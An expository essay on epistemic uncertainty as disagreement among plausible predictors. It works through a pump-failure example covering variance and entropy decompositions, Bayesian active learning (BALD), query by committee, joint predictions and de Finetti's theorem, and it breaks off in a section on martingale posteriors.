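# Epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among plausible predictors

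## Two kinds of uncertainty that one forecast cannot tell apart

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself. Statisticians, engineers and machine-learning researchers distinguish the two because a probability alone does not show which kind it reflects. Suppose a forecaster gives a pump of a new design a 50% chance of failing within its first year. In case A, every forecasting model that fits the evidence gives 0.5. In case B, two models fit the evidence equally well, but one gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.1. The forecaster has no reason to prefer either and averages them: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The forecast is the same as in case A, although the forecaster in case B does not know whether failure is likely or unlikely.

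A predictor is a function that takes an input, here a description of the pump and its use, and returns a probability for each possible outcome. A predictor is plausible if the data and the background assumptions do not rule it out. The marginal prediction is the average of all plausible predictors, weighted by their credibility, and it is a probability distribution for one outcome. The true outcome probabilities are those with which the outcomes in fact occur for a given input. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain for someone who knew these true probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what they are. Case A contains only aleatoric uncertainty, provided that the truth lies among the plausible predictors. Case B contains both kinds, since a forecaster who learned that 0.9 was right would still not know whether this pump would fail.

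In Bayesian statistics, the credibility weights form the posterior, the probability distribution over predictors, or over their parameters, given the data. Bayes' rule multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability it assigned to the observed outcome, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. In case B, both weights start at one half. If one pump of the design fails, the weight on the 0.9 predictor rises to 0.9, and a second failure raises it to about 0.988. In case A, more failure records never change the forecast, because all the plausible predictors assign the same probability to each record. This is why many definitions call epistemic uncertainty "reducible" and aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible".

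Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider the extreme case of a coin whose chance of heads might be anything from 0 to 1. If every value is equally credible, which is how they represent complete ignorance, the marginal prediction for heads averages over these values and is 1/2. The prediction is also 1/2 if the coin is certainly fair, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* describes an older puzzle, which it traces to the mathematician Laplace, about a coin that is biased in an unknown direction. Someone with no reason to favour either side should give heads a probability of 1/2, even though the coin's own chance of heads is certainly not 1/2. Case B has the same structure, because neither plausible predictor gives 0.5.

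### Entropy

Entropy, the usual measure of a forecast's uncertainty, does not separate the cases either. It is the average surprise expected under a probability distribution. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of −ln p, which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. Entropy weights each surprise by the outcome's probability, so H = −Σ p ln p. Both outcomes of a fair coin have a surprise of −ln 0.5 = 0.693, so the entropy is 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), the highest possible for two outcomes. A forecast of 0.9 has an entropy of only 0.325 nats, because the outcome with a surprise of 2.303 has a probability of 0.1 and the other has a surprise of just 0.105.

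The marginal prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats in both case A and case B. Before they are averaged, the predictors each have an entropy of 0.693 nats in case A but 0.325 nats in case B. Both predictors in case B are fairly confident, and the forecaster's maximal uncertainty comes from their disagreement. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accordingly regard entropy as a measure of how predictable a random experiment is, and so as closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to ignorance.

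### How the terms spread

Probability has had two meanings since its mathematical theory began. Hacking (2006), in *Duality*, a chapter of *The Emergence of Probability* (first published in 1975), dates the birth of probability to the decade around 1660. Huygens published the first textbook in 1657. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt drew statistical inferences from mortality records, and the *Port Royal Logic* summarised Pascal's wager on the existence of God, which applied probabilistic reasoning outside games of chance. Hacking called the concept that emerged "Janus-faced", after the Roman god with two faces. One side concerns chance processes, such as a die before the throw, and the other concerns belief, such as a guess about a die already thrown and covered. He named these sides "aleatoric", from the Latin for dice, and "epistemological". Other philosophers used other pairs of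 terms, such as Popper's "objective" and "subjective".

Engineers took up the distinction for practical reasons. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) estimates how often earthquakes will shake a site beyond a given level, and for much of the eastern United States the records are too thin to show which model of the earthquakes is right. According to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, analysts have used the two terms widely since the 1980s, representing epistemic uncertainty by alternative credible models and aleatory variability by randomness within a model. Two large 1989 studies, one by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one by the Electric Power Research Institute, calculated hazards for nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Their mean results differed significantly at most sites, which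 showed how much the choice of experts and procedures could matter, though nobody found a completely satisfactory explanation for the differences.

That failure led two federal agencies and the Institute to set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993. SSHAC's *Recommendations for PSHA* advised analysts to represent "the legitimate range of technically supportable interpretations" among informed experts, together with the credibility of each, instead of looking for a single correct interpretation of a hard question. The result is a weighted collection of plausible predictors built from people's judgements.

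In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, the panel that reviewed the committee's work complained that the split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depended on the analyst's choice of model. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) builds that dependence into its definitions by calling an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it. The two kinds also mix in practice, as *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from past records, so their knowledge of that randomness is incomplete.

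The panel also doubted that the distinction should always affect decisions. The uncertainty about a coin flip is all aleatory before the flip and all epistemic afterward, while the coin is still covered, but a rational person should bet the same way both times. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1988), in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making*, had argued, to the contrary, that two situations can match in every probability and utility and still motivate different decisions. They illustrated this with the example of Miss Julie, who is invited to bet on three tennis matches.

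The two positions conflict less when a person can do something other than bet. The panel's coin is a good argument about a single bet that has to be placed now. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a decision-maker can often refuse to decide, wait, or collect data that would reduce the uncertainty. Testing a few pumps before ordering a thousand could help the owner in case B, while the owner in case A has nothing to learn about the failure rate. The panel also accepted that a design should take into account the chance that later research will raise the estimated hazard above a legal limit and force an expensive retrofit.

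The terms became common in machine learning after Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) applied them to neural networks that label each pixel of an image or estimate its depth. In their illustration of pixel labelling, aleatoric uncertainty was higher at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. Epistemic uncertainty was higher at pixels that were hard to interpret, including a footpath that the network failed to recognise. They argued that large datasets remove most epistemic uncertainty, so modelling aleatoric uncertainty is more useful when data are plentiful. But they also noted that a network that models only aleatoric uncertainty cannot identify inputs unlike those it was trained on, and this limitation gave later researchers much of their motive. Hüllermeier and Waegeman then wrote a general introduction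 to the subject. In one of their examples, a person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as about how a coin will land, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

### Where ignorance about a predictor comes from

Limited data is the most familiar source of epistemic uncertainty. Five failures among ten pumps are only about 1.2 times as probable at a true failure rate of 0.5 as at 0.4, so both rates stay plausible. With 500 failures among a thousand pumps, the ratio is about 700 million, and 0.4 is no longer plausible. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) expresses this source as the average distance, over datasets of a given size, between the predictor that best fits the dataset and the best predictor in the same class of models. More data shrink this distance if they are informative.

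The training procedure also adds variation. A neural network starts from random parameter values and processes its examples in a random order, and training may stop before it reaches the best fit. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different predictors. Haußmann and colleagues count this variation as epistemic because it concerns what the learner has managed to infer and because better optimisation can reduce it. It is still an unusual kind of ignorance, since the evidence is the same in both runs and the spread between them depends partly on engineering choices unrelated to pumps.

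Uncertainty also depends on the model class, the set of predictors from which training selects. If the true outcome probabilities lie outside the class, a condition known as misspecification, even unlimited data and perfect training yield only the best approximation in the class. Widening the class reduces that risk but leaves more candidates to rule out with data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a toy problem in which each predictor is a rectangle that assigns points inside it to one category and points outside it to the other. When the class contains only upright rectangles, all those that fit the data agree on two of three new points. When it also includes tilted rectangles, those that fit the same data disagree about all three. Neural networks form an extremely wide class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think that one can usually ignore the risk that this class is too narrow,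 but that ignorance from limited data tends to be high, especially where data are sparse.

Haußmann and colleagues add a change of setting to these sources. A predictor trained on pumps in fresh water may be used on pumps in salt water, where the true outcome probabilities are different. Most methods assume that new cases resemble the old ones, so whether the estimated uncertainty rises depends on the method. Comparing predictors can help reveal scarce data and unstable training, which tend to produce predictors that differ. It may miss the error when a whole class of predictors is wrong, because they may agree closely on a wrong answer.

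"Model uncertainty" has two meanings in this literature. Kendall and Gal, like Haußmann and colleagues, use it to mean epistemic uncertainty in general. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reserve it for uncertainty about the right model class, and call the rest of epistemic uncertainty "approximation uncertainty".

### Uncertainty about parameters and uncertainty about predictions

A predictor usually has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish inference uncertainty, which concerns parameters or functions, from predictive uncertainty, which concerns future observations. Uncertainty about the parameters does not always make the outcome probabilities uncertain. Suppose a pump fails with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where x is a measurement on the pump and w is a parameter that, given the data, is equally likely to be +1 or −1. At x = 0 both values of w give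 a probability of 0.5, which is case A. At x = 2.197 one value gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, which is case B. The posterior over w is the same in both cases, but the predictions agree completely for one pump and conflict sharply for the other.

Two large neural networks can differ in millions of parameters and still return the same probabilities for every input, for instance when one is a copy of the other with its internal units in a different order. An analyst therefore has to measure disagreement between the predictors' outputs at the input in question. Outputs have a further advantage, which Haußmann and colleagues stress, because an analyst can compare a forecast with what then happens but cannot observe the true parameters.

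### The claim at issue

Researchers who accept all of this can still lose the distinction through their choice of summary. Kendall and Gal describe the posterior as capturing "the set of plausible model parameters", which amounts to a set of plausible predictors. For classification, however, they average the sampled networks' probabilities and summarise the result by its entropy, which is 0.693 nats in both case A and case B. Their formula for continuous quantities does better because it includes a separate term that is zero when all the sampled networks agree.

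The claim at issue is that epistemic uncertainty is this second kind of quantity, the variation among plausible predictors, rather than the spread of the averaged forecast. Its adherents differ over how to represent that variation. Bayesians use a probability distribution over predictors and measure epistemic uncertainty by how much learning the right predictor would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Proponents of the joint-prediction view look for ignorance in forecasts of several outcomes together, since in case B what happens to one pump affects the forecast for the next. Proponents of the set view keep the plausible predictors without weighting them, so their answer in case B is the pair 0.1 and 0.9 rather than an average. Other researchers try to get the same information from a single predictor, often by training it to return a second-order distribution, which is a probability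 distribution over outcome probabilities. The decision-theoretic objection is to the division itself. Its proponents start from the decision a forecast has to serve and the losses attached to that decision, and they doubt that two fixed categories are enough for every question people ask about uncertainty.

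## The Bayesian view: a probability distribution over predictors

In the Bayesian view, ignorance about the world is uncertainty about which predictor is right, and a forecaster should express it as a probability distribution over predictors. The forecaster in case B assigns a probability of one half to each of the two predictors. The 50% forecast for the pump is one summary of that distribution. Another is how far the predictors' forecasts for the pump differ, which Bayesians take as the epistemic uncertainty about the pump.

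### Why the uncertainty takes the form of probabilities

The case for this view begins with the more general claim that probability is the right measure of any uncertainty. *The Philosophy of Statistics* (Lindley, 2000) collects the main arguments for that claim. Lindley's own argument uses an urn of N balls, R of them red, from which someone draws one at random. If a person finds an event exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball, then R/N measures that person's uncertainty about the event. Proportions of balls add and multiply in the same way as probabilities, so uncertainties measured this way must follow the rules of probability too.

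People who break those rules can lose whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster will pay £0.60 for a ticket that pays £1 if the pump fails, and £0.60 for another that pays £1 if it survives. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster spends £1.20 to receive £1. Bruno de Finetti, who developed this betting argument, also had a version without money, in which the forecaster states a number x for each event and receives a penalty of (x − 1)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. Stating 0.6 for both failure and survival gives a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not the pump fails, while stating 0.5 for both gives only 0.50. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage derived the same rules from assumptions about reasonable decisions.

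These arguments apply to any uncertain proposition, whether it is that this pump will fail or that the 0.9 predictor is right. People could even settle a bet on the predictor by running a thousand pumps, since either about 900 or about 100 would fail. Anyone who accepts the arguments should therefore give each plausible predictor a weight. Lindley claimed only that a reasonable person would want such weights, not that they are easy to find, and he acknowledged that Peter Walley's 1991 critique of the axioms was a fine one.

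The forecaster can keep the distribution over predictors after averaging it into a single probability, which also answers the complaint that a single probability hides ignorance. The average is enough for a single bet, but anyone who could test pumps before betting can still use the full distribution.

Each predictor returns a probability for a given pump, and that probability gets the predictor's weight. The result is a second-order distribution. In case A, all the weight is on 0.5, and in case B, half is on 0.9 and half on 0.1. The two standard ways to split the total uncertainty in such a distribution use variance and entropy.

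### The variance split

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Let y be the outcome, m the mean of the marginal prediction and μ the mean under one particular predictor. Then

y − m = (y − μ) + (μ − m).

Square both sides and average, first over the outcomes under each predictor and then over the predictors. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(y − μ)(μ − m), but it averages to zero because the distances of outcomes from a predictor's own mean cancel out. The two squared terms remain, and they give the law of total variance:

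total variance = average variance within predictors + variance between predictors' means.

The first term on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty and the second represents epistemic uncertainty. If y is 1 when the pump fails and 0 when it survives, a predictor that gives failure probability p has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The total is the average of p(1 − p) plus the variance of p. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) uses this form for each possible label.

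In case A, every predictor has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the forecasts are identical, so the variance between them is 0 and the total is 0.25. In case B, each predictor has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two forecasts each lie 0.4 from their mean, so the variance between them is 0.4² = 0.16. The total is again 0.25, but almost two thirds of it comes from disagreement.

The split also shows the effect of data when the forecast does not change. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weight on every failure rate from 0 to 1. After five failures among ten pumps, the forecast is 0.5, the total variance is 0.25, and the variance between predictors is about 0.019. After 500 failures among a thousand pumps, the forecast and total variance are the same, but the variance between predictors has fallen to about 0.00025.

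Variance is in squared units, so if a forecast is of a pump's lifetime in hours, every term is in hours squared. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, suggest taking square roots, which restores the original unit. However, the roots of the parts don't sum to the root of the total. In case B they are 0.3 within predictors and 0.4 between them, and the total is 0.5 because 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5².

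### The entropy split

The entropy split uses average surprise instead of squared distance. Someone who learned which predictor was right would replace the marginal prediction with that predictor's forecast. The uncertainty left after that is, on average, the average entropy within predictors. The amount removed is the mutual information between the outcome and the predictor, so

total entropy = average entropy within predictors + mutual information.

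In case A this gives 0.693 = 0.693 + 0 nats, because knowing the right predictor wouldn't change the forecast. In case B it gives 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368 nats.

Mutual information is symmetrical, so learning the outcome reduces uncertainty about the predictor by as much, on average, as learning the predictor reduces uncertainty about the outcome. In Case B, the forecaster starts with a weight of one half on each predictor, which gives an entropy of 0.693 nats. One pump's result, whether failure or survival, changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.325, a reduction of 0.368 nats. The same quantity therefore measures both ignorance about a pump and how much we can expect to learn by testing it.

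It is also a measure of disagreement in a literal sense. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. Applied here, it is the extra surprise that a person who relied on the mean forecast would face, on average, if a particular predictor were right. If that predictor gives outcome y a probability p(y) and the mean forecast gives it m(y), the divergence is Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/m(y)]. For the 0.9 predictor in case B it comes to

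0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

The 0.1 predictor is just as far from the mean on the other side, so the average divergence is also 0.368, the same as the mutual information.

Mutual information and the average divergence are always equal. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so each divergence splits into Σ p(y) ln p(y), which is minus the predictor's own entropy, and −Σ p(y) ln m(y). Averaging the first term over the predictors gives minus their average entropy. Averaging the second replaces p(y) with m(y), which is defined as the average of the p(y), and gives −Σ m(y) ln m(y), the total entropy. The average divergence is therefore the total entropy minus the average entropy within predictors. A divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so mutual information is zero only when all predictors with nonzero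 weight give the same forecast. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that, for an ensemble with equally weighted members, mutual information equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the members' forecasts, a standard measure of how far apart several distributions are.

The variance and entropy splits can rank the same inputs differently. The table adds two more pairs of equally weighted forecasts to the running example.

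| Forecasts of failure | Total variance = within + between | Total entropy = within + mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (case A) | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 | 0.693 = 0.693 + 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 (case B) | 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16 | 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.25 = 0.24 + 0.01 | 0.693 = 0.673 + 0.020 |
| 0.19 and 0.01 | 0.09 = 0.0819 + 0.0081 | 0.325 = 0.271 + 0.054 |

Forecasts of 0.19 and 0.01 are slightly closer together than forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4, so the variance between them is lower. But the mutual information is more than twice as high for the first pair, because it depends on the logarithms of probability ratios. A failure is 19 times as probable under one predictor in that pair as under the other, so a single failure would be strong evidence about which is right.

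Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, recall an older result that links variance and entropy to ways of penalising forecasts. Variance is the squared error a forecaster expects from their best single guess. Entropy is the penalty they expect for a full probability forecast, scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Grünefeld and colleagues choose variance, partly because critics have objected that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance.

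### From experiments to committees

Statisticians used this quantity long before anyone called it epistemic uncertainty. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted Shannon's information theory to measure how much an experiment adds to the experimenter's existing knowledge, expressed as a prior distribution over the parameters. He applied the measure to designing experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Its average over the possible results is the mutual information between the result and the parameters. A one-year trial of one pump provides 0.368 nats on average in case B and none in case A.

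The measure also shows which trial to run. In the pump example, the pump fails with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where w is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A trial at x = 0 yields no information about w, because both values give a failure probability of 0.5. A trial at x = 2.197 yields 0.368 nats. At x = 4.595, the two values of w give failure probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the trial yields 0.637 nats. The upper limit is 0.693 nats, or one bit, which would require one value of w to make failure certain and the other to make it impossible.

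In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky showed how a learner could find such inputs without calculating the information directly. They studied predictors that give a definite yes or no, with no noise in the labels, and assumed that one of the available predictors was exactly right. Every predictor that fits the labels so far is then equally credible. A new label rules out those that predicted the opposite, so the learner gains most, exactly one bit, when as many predictors answer yes as answer no. For most models nobody can measure the size of these two groups. They therefore drew a committee of predictors at random from those that fit the data, and asked for the label of an input on which half the committee answered yes and half no. They called this "the principle of maximal disagreement".

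In their simplest example, the learner looks for a hidden number between 0 and 1, and each query reveals whether the number lies above or below a chosen point. A very large committee splits evenly only at the middle of the remaining interval, so each query is made there and halves the interval. Ten such queries shrink it to less than a thousandth of its original length. Ten queries at random points leave about a sixth on average, because most of them fall outside the remaining interval. More complex simulations used perceptrons, simple classifiers that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. With a committee of just two, the error in the long run fell exponentially with the number of queries, whereas with random examples it fell only in inverse proportion to their number.

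The learner in these simulations went through random inputs until the committee disagreed about one. Such inputs become rare as the committee improves, and Seung and colleagues found that the search time grew as the inverse of the error. They left open whether their results held beyond their toy models. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) partly answered this in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, proving that the error falls exponentially whenever the information gained by a two-member committee stays above some positive minimum.

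### BALD: choosing which label to buy

Real labels are noisy, which makes an even split in a committee an unreliable guide to which input to label. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule that also works with noise. In active learning, the learner has many unlabelled inputs, pays for each label, and chooses which to buy. The rule, called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), is to buy the label that has the highest mutual information with the model's parameters.

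There are two ways to calculate the score. A learner could work out, for each candidate input and each possible label, what the posterior would become and how much its entropy would fall. With a thousand candidates and two possible labels, this means two thousand updates of the posterior, each followed by an entropy calculation over what may be a huge number of parameters. Since mutual information is symmetrical, the learner can measure the entropy of the label instead:

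BALD score = entropy of the mean forecast − average entropy of the individual forecasts.

This is the epistemic term of the entropy split. Computing it requires only the current posterior, and for a yes-or-no label each entropy is a simple function of one probability. It also works for models with infinitely many parameters, for which the entropy of the posterior isn't well defined. Houlsby and colleagues used one such model, the Gaussian process classifier, which places a probability distribution directly over functions.

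The subtraction stops a learner from buying labels that are merely noisy. Suppose three pumps have the same mean forecast of 0.5. For the first, all the predictors give 0.5. For the second, half give 0.51 and half give 0.49. For the third, half give 0.9 and half give 0.1. Maximum entropy sampling, which buys the label with the most uncertain mean forecast, ranks the three equally. A committee whose members each vote for the more likely outcome splits evenly on both the second and third pumps, because the votes leave out each member's confidence. The BALD scores are 0, 0.0002 and 0.368. The first pump's label is as hard to predict as a binary label can be, but buying it would leave the posterior unchanged.

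Houlsby and colleagues point out that maximum entropy sampling was designed for continuous measurements with the same amount of noise at every input. In that setting, the average entropy within predictors is constant, so dropping it doesn't change the ranking. In classification, the noise varies from input to input, and learners that don't account for this can keep requesting labels near the boundary between categories, where the outcomes may be close to random.

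The authors tested this on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes. Maximum entropy sampling and query by committee both did badly, while BALD avoided the block. On many of the real datasets, maximum entropy sampling did as well as BALD, which the authors attributed to a lack of noise in those data. Across all the classification tests, the other methods needed more labels on average than BALD to come close to the accuracy available from the whole pool. The closest method needed a median of only 1.4 extra labels, but it also required far more computation and had to know the test inputs in advance. The tests therefore support the reasoning about noise more strongly than a large general advantage for BALD. BALD also sometimes chose poorly at the start, possibly because the model had overfitted the first few labels.

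BALD is greedy, since it picks the best next point to label without planning the whole sequence. Finding the best sequence is computationally intractable in general, but earlier theoretical work had shown that greedy choices can perform nearly as well.

### Dividing the uncertainty of a forecast

Depeweg and colleagues used the same quantity to choose data and to describe a forecast. They added a random input to a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. The random input let the model represent complicated noise, such as outcomes that cluster around two separate values. They counted uncertainty about the weights as epistemic, and variation from the random input and from ordinary measurement noise as aleatoric. They applied both splits to this model and showed that the epistemic term of the entropy split was the expected gain in information from observing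 the outcome.

One test used 750 points generated from a wavy curve whose noise varied along its length. Most of the points lay in three clusters. The mutual information was highest in the sparse gaps between them, where more data would help, but these gaps did not stand out in the total entropy. Another test used a simulated system in which an object that crosses one edge of a square returns to the opposite side. The data were thinnest in one corner, but mutual information was highest in another, next to the edge where the sudden return made the behaviour harder to learn. Disagreement among plausible predictors thus depends on both how difficult the pattern is and how many examples are nearby.

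The model then chose its own additional data for 150 rounds and was scored by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to new observations, where higher is better. Choosing by mutual information instead of total entropy improved the score from 0.57 to 1.18 on the simulated system and from −1.92 to −1.79 on the wavy curve. On a third problem the results were nearly equal (−2.04 against −2.06), because total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together there. All three problems were small and artificial, and each result came from five repetitions. The results show that the split can guide data collection. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept this, but they doubt that mutual information accurately estimates how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove.

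### What the view assumes

The numbers depend on the prior, the forecaster's weights before seeing any data. If the forecaster in case B had started with a weight of 0.99 on the 0.1 predictor, the forecast would be 0.108 and the mutual information only 0.017 nats, less than a twentieth of the figure under equal weights, even though nobody has tested a pump. That low figure is correct if the forecaster had good grounds for the prior; otherwise it reflects an arbitrary choice. Starting from this prior, a single failure would raise the weight on the 0.9 predictor from 0.01 to 0.083 and the mutual information from 0.017 to 0.125 nats. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, data reduce disagreement on average, but a surprising result can increase it.

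Good priors are hard to choose for a neural network because its individual weights have no meaning that an expert on pumps could judge. The choice matters less with enough informative data, provided the prior didn't exclude the truth. But epistemic uncertainty is most interesting where data are scarce, and there the prior has the most influence.

The view also assumes that the class of predictors contains the truth. Suppose the pumps fail half the time, but the forecaster considers only two predictors, which put the probability of failure at 0.9 and 0.1. Among a hundred pumps, 55 failures and 45 survivals would be an ordinary result. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 predictor by nine and each survival divides them by nine, so the ten extra failures leave odds of about 3.5 billion to one. Disagreement has practically vanished, and the forecast is 0.9 when the true probability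 is 0.5. If the forecaster had included a 0.5 predictor, the same records would have favoured it over the 0.9 predictor by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that learners normally take the model class as valid because they can't draw useful conclusions without some assumptions, and that expressing uncertainty about the class itself doesn't seem feasible in practice.

Finally, the calculated posterior has to be close to the true one. Exact calculation is impossible for most neural networks, so researchers use approximations, which can distort the split between epistemic uncertainty and noise. Depeweg and colleagues compared several approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method used as the standard of accuracy. The approximation they adopted gave a similar split, but others, including the widely used variational Bayes, did not. *Mitigating the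 Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) attributes such errors in the same kind of network to different combinations of weights and random inputs that can explain the training data equally well. A simple approximation reproduced the training data well but divided the uncertainty inaccurately between the weights and the noise, so a good fit does not establish that a model's epistemic term is right.

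## The joint-prediction view: ignorance as dependence between forecasts

On the joint-prediction view, a forecaster has epistemic uncertainty to the extent that seeing one outcome would change their forecast of the next. For example, someone who doesn't know how often a new design of pump fails can learn about the rate from the first failure, while someone who already knows the rate has no reason to change their forecast. Proponents of this view therefore examine the joint prediction, which is the probability distribution for several outcomes together, and don't need to identify the predictors underlying it.

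*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A neural network predicts how a randomly chosen person would label the drawing and gives each label a probability of 0.5. Suppose two people label it independently. Both of the following joint predictions fit the network's forecast for one person.

| First label, second label | People really do split evenly | The network has seen too little data |
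|---|---|---|
| rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Under the first joint prediction, learning that one person answered "rabbit" leaves the probability that the other did too at 0.5. Under the second, it raises that probability to 1, because everyone gives the same answer and the only uncertainty is which one. A conventional network returns only marginal predictions. Multiplying them gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in every row, as if all the uncertainty were aleatoric.

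### From dependence to disagreement

Case B lies between these extremes. Let p be the failure probability that a predictor gives for a pump. If that predictor is right, two pumps with the same description fail independently, so both fail with probability p². The forecaster doesn't know which predictor is right and averages over them. Writing 1 for a failure,

P(1,1) = average of p², and P(1) = average of p.

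The average of a square minus the square of the average is the variance, so

P(1,1) − P(1)² = variance of p.

In case B, P(1,1) = (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, which exceeds the product of the two separate forecasts, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, by 0.16. This difference equals the epistemic term of the variance split, and it is computed from forecasts of outcomes alone. One observed failure raises the next forecast from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. In case A, P(1,1) is 0.25, so the difference is zero and the forecast stays at 0.5 after a failure.

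The same reasoning works for two different inputs, with a covariance in place of the variance. For the earlier pump with the unknown parameter w, the two values of w give failure probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at x = 2.197, and 0.1 and 0.9 at x = −2.197. If there is one pump at each input, the probability that both fail is 0.09 under either value of w, so the covariance is 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16. Observing that the first pump failed lowers the forecast for the second from 0.5 to 0.18.

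Joint predictions also determine the entropy version of epistemic uncertainty. In case B, seeing one pump's result reduces the entropy of the forecast for the next by 0.222 nats on average. Knowing the right predictor would reduce it by more, 0.368 nats, because a single result only partly identifies the predictor. As more pumps are observed, the average reduction approaches 0.368 nats.

Joint predictions for pairs determine the variance split, but the entropy split can require longer joint predictions. Suppose a third forecaster gives a weight of 0.32 to each of the predictors 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.36 to the predictor 0.5. The mean is again 0.5 and the variance 0.16, so the joint prediction for two pumps is the same as in case B. The mutual information between outcome and predictor still differs, at 0.368 nats in case B and 0.444 nats for the third forecaster. The joint predictions for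 three pumps also match. They first differ for four pumps, where the probability that all fail is 0.328 in case B and 0.3425 for the third forecaster.

### De Finetti's theorem

The derivation began with a collection of predictors and arrived at dependence between outcomes. De Finetti proved that one can also go the other way. A forecaster treats a sequence of outcomes as exchangeable if their order makes no difference to its probability, so that "fail, survive, survive" is as probable as "survive, survive, fail". De Finetti's theorem states that if this holds for a sequence that could continue forever, then the probability of any particular sequence of n outcomes with k failures is

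average of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over some distribution of p. The forecaster acts exactly like someone who has a probability distribution over failure rates and regards the pumps as independent once the rate is known. The rate p is the share of failures in the endless sequence.

*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) stresses that de Finetti meant exchangeability as a judgement expressing a person's information, not as a physical property of the sequence. A person who states forecasts only about pumps, and considers their order irrelevant, already has a second-order distribution. This answers one objection to the Bayesian view, that people can't have sensible probabilities for predictors because they can't observe them.

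If the sequence could not continue forever, a forecast may not be a mixture of predictors, even when order is irrelevant. Suppose we draw two pumps without replacement from a box containing one sound pump and one faulty one, and write 1 for a faulty pump. The order is irrelevant, but P(1,1) = 0, so P(1,1) − P(1)² = −0.25. In a mixture, this difference would be the variance of the predictors' failure probabilities, which cannot be negative, so no mixture can produce this forecast. The first failure makes a second impossible because no faulty pumps remain, not because we have learned about a failure rate.

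Osband and colleagues apply the theorem to pairs of inputs and labels. If the pairs are exchangeable, they are independent conditional on some unknown object. In a Bayesian neural network, that object is the network's parameters. Osband and colleagues instead take it to be the predictor itself, the function from inputs to probabilities, so they accept any architecture that gives good joint predictions. Their own design, the epinet, is a small network attached to an ordinary one.

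### Martingale posteriors

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turn this idea into a method. They argue that uncertainty about a quantity such as a failure rate comes from missing observations, because anyone who had seen the entire population would know the rate. A forecaster can therefore simulate the missing observations by drawing an imaginary outcome from the current forecast, updating the forecast as if the outcome were real, and repeating these steps until the rate settles. Running the simulation many times gives a distribution of final rates.

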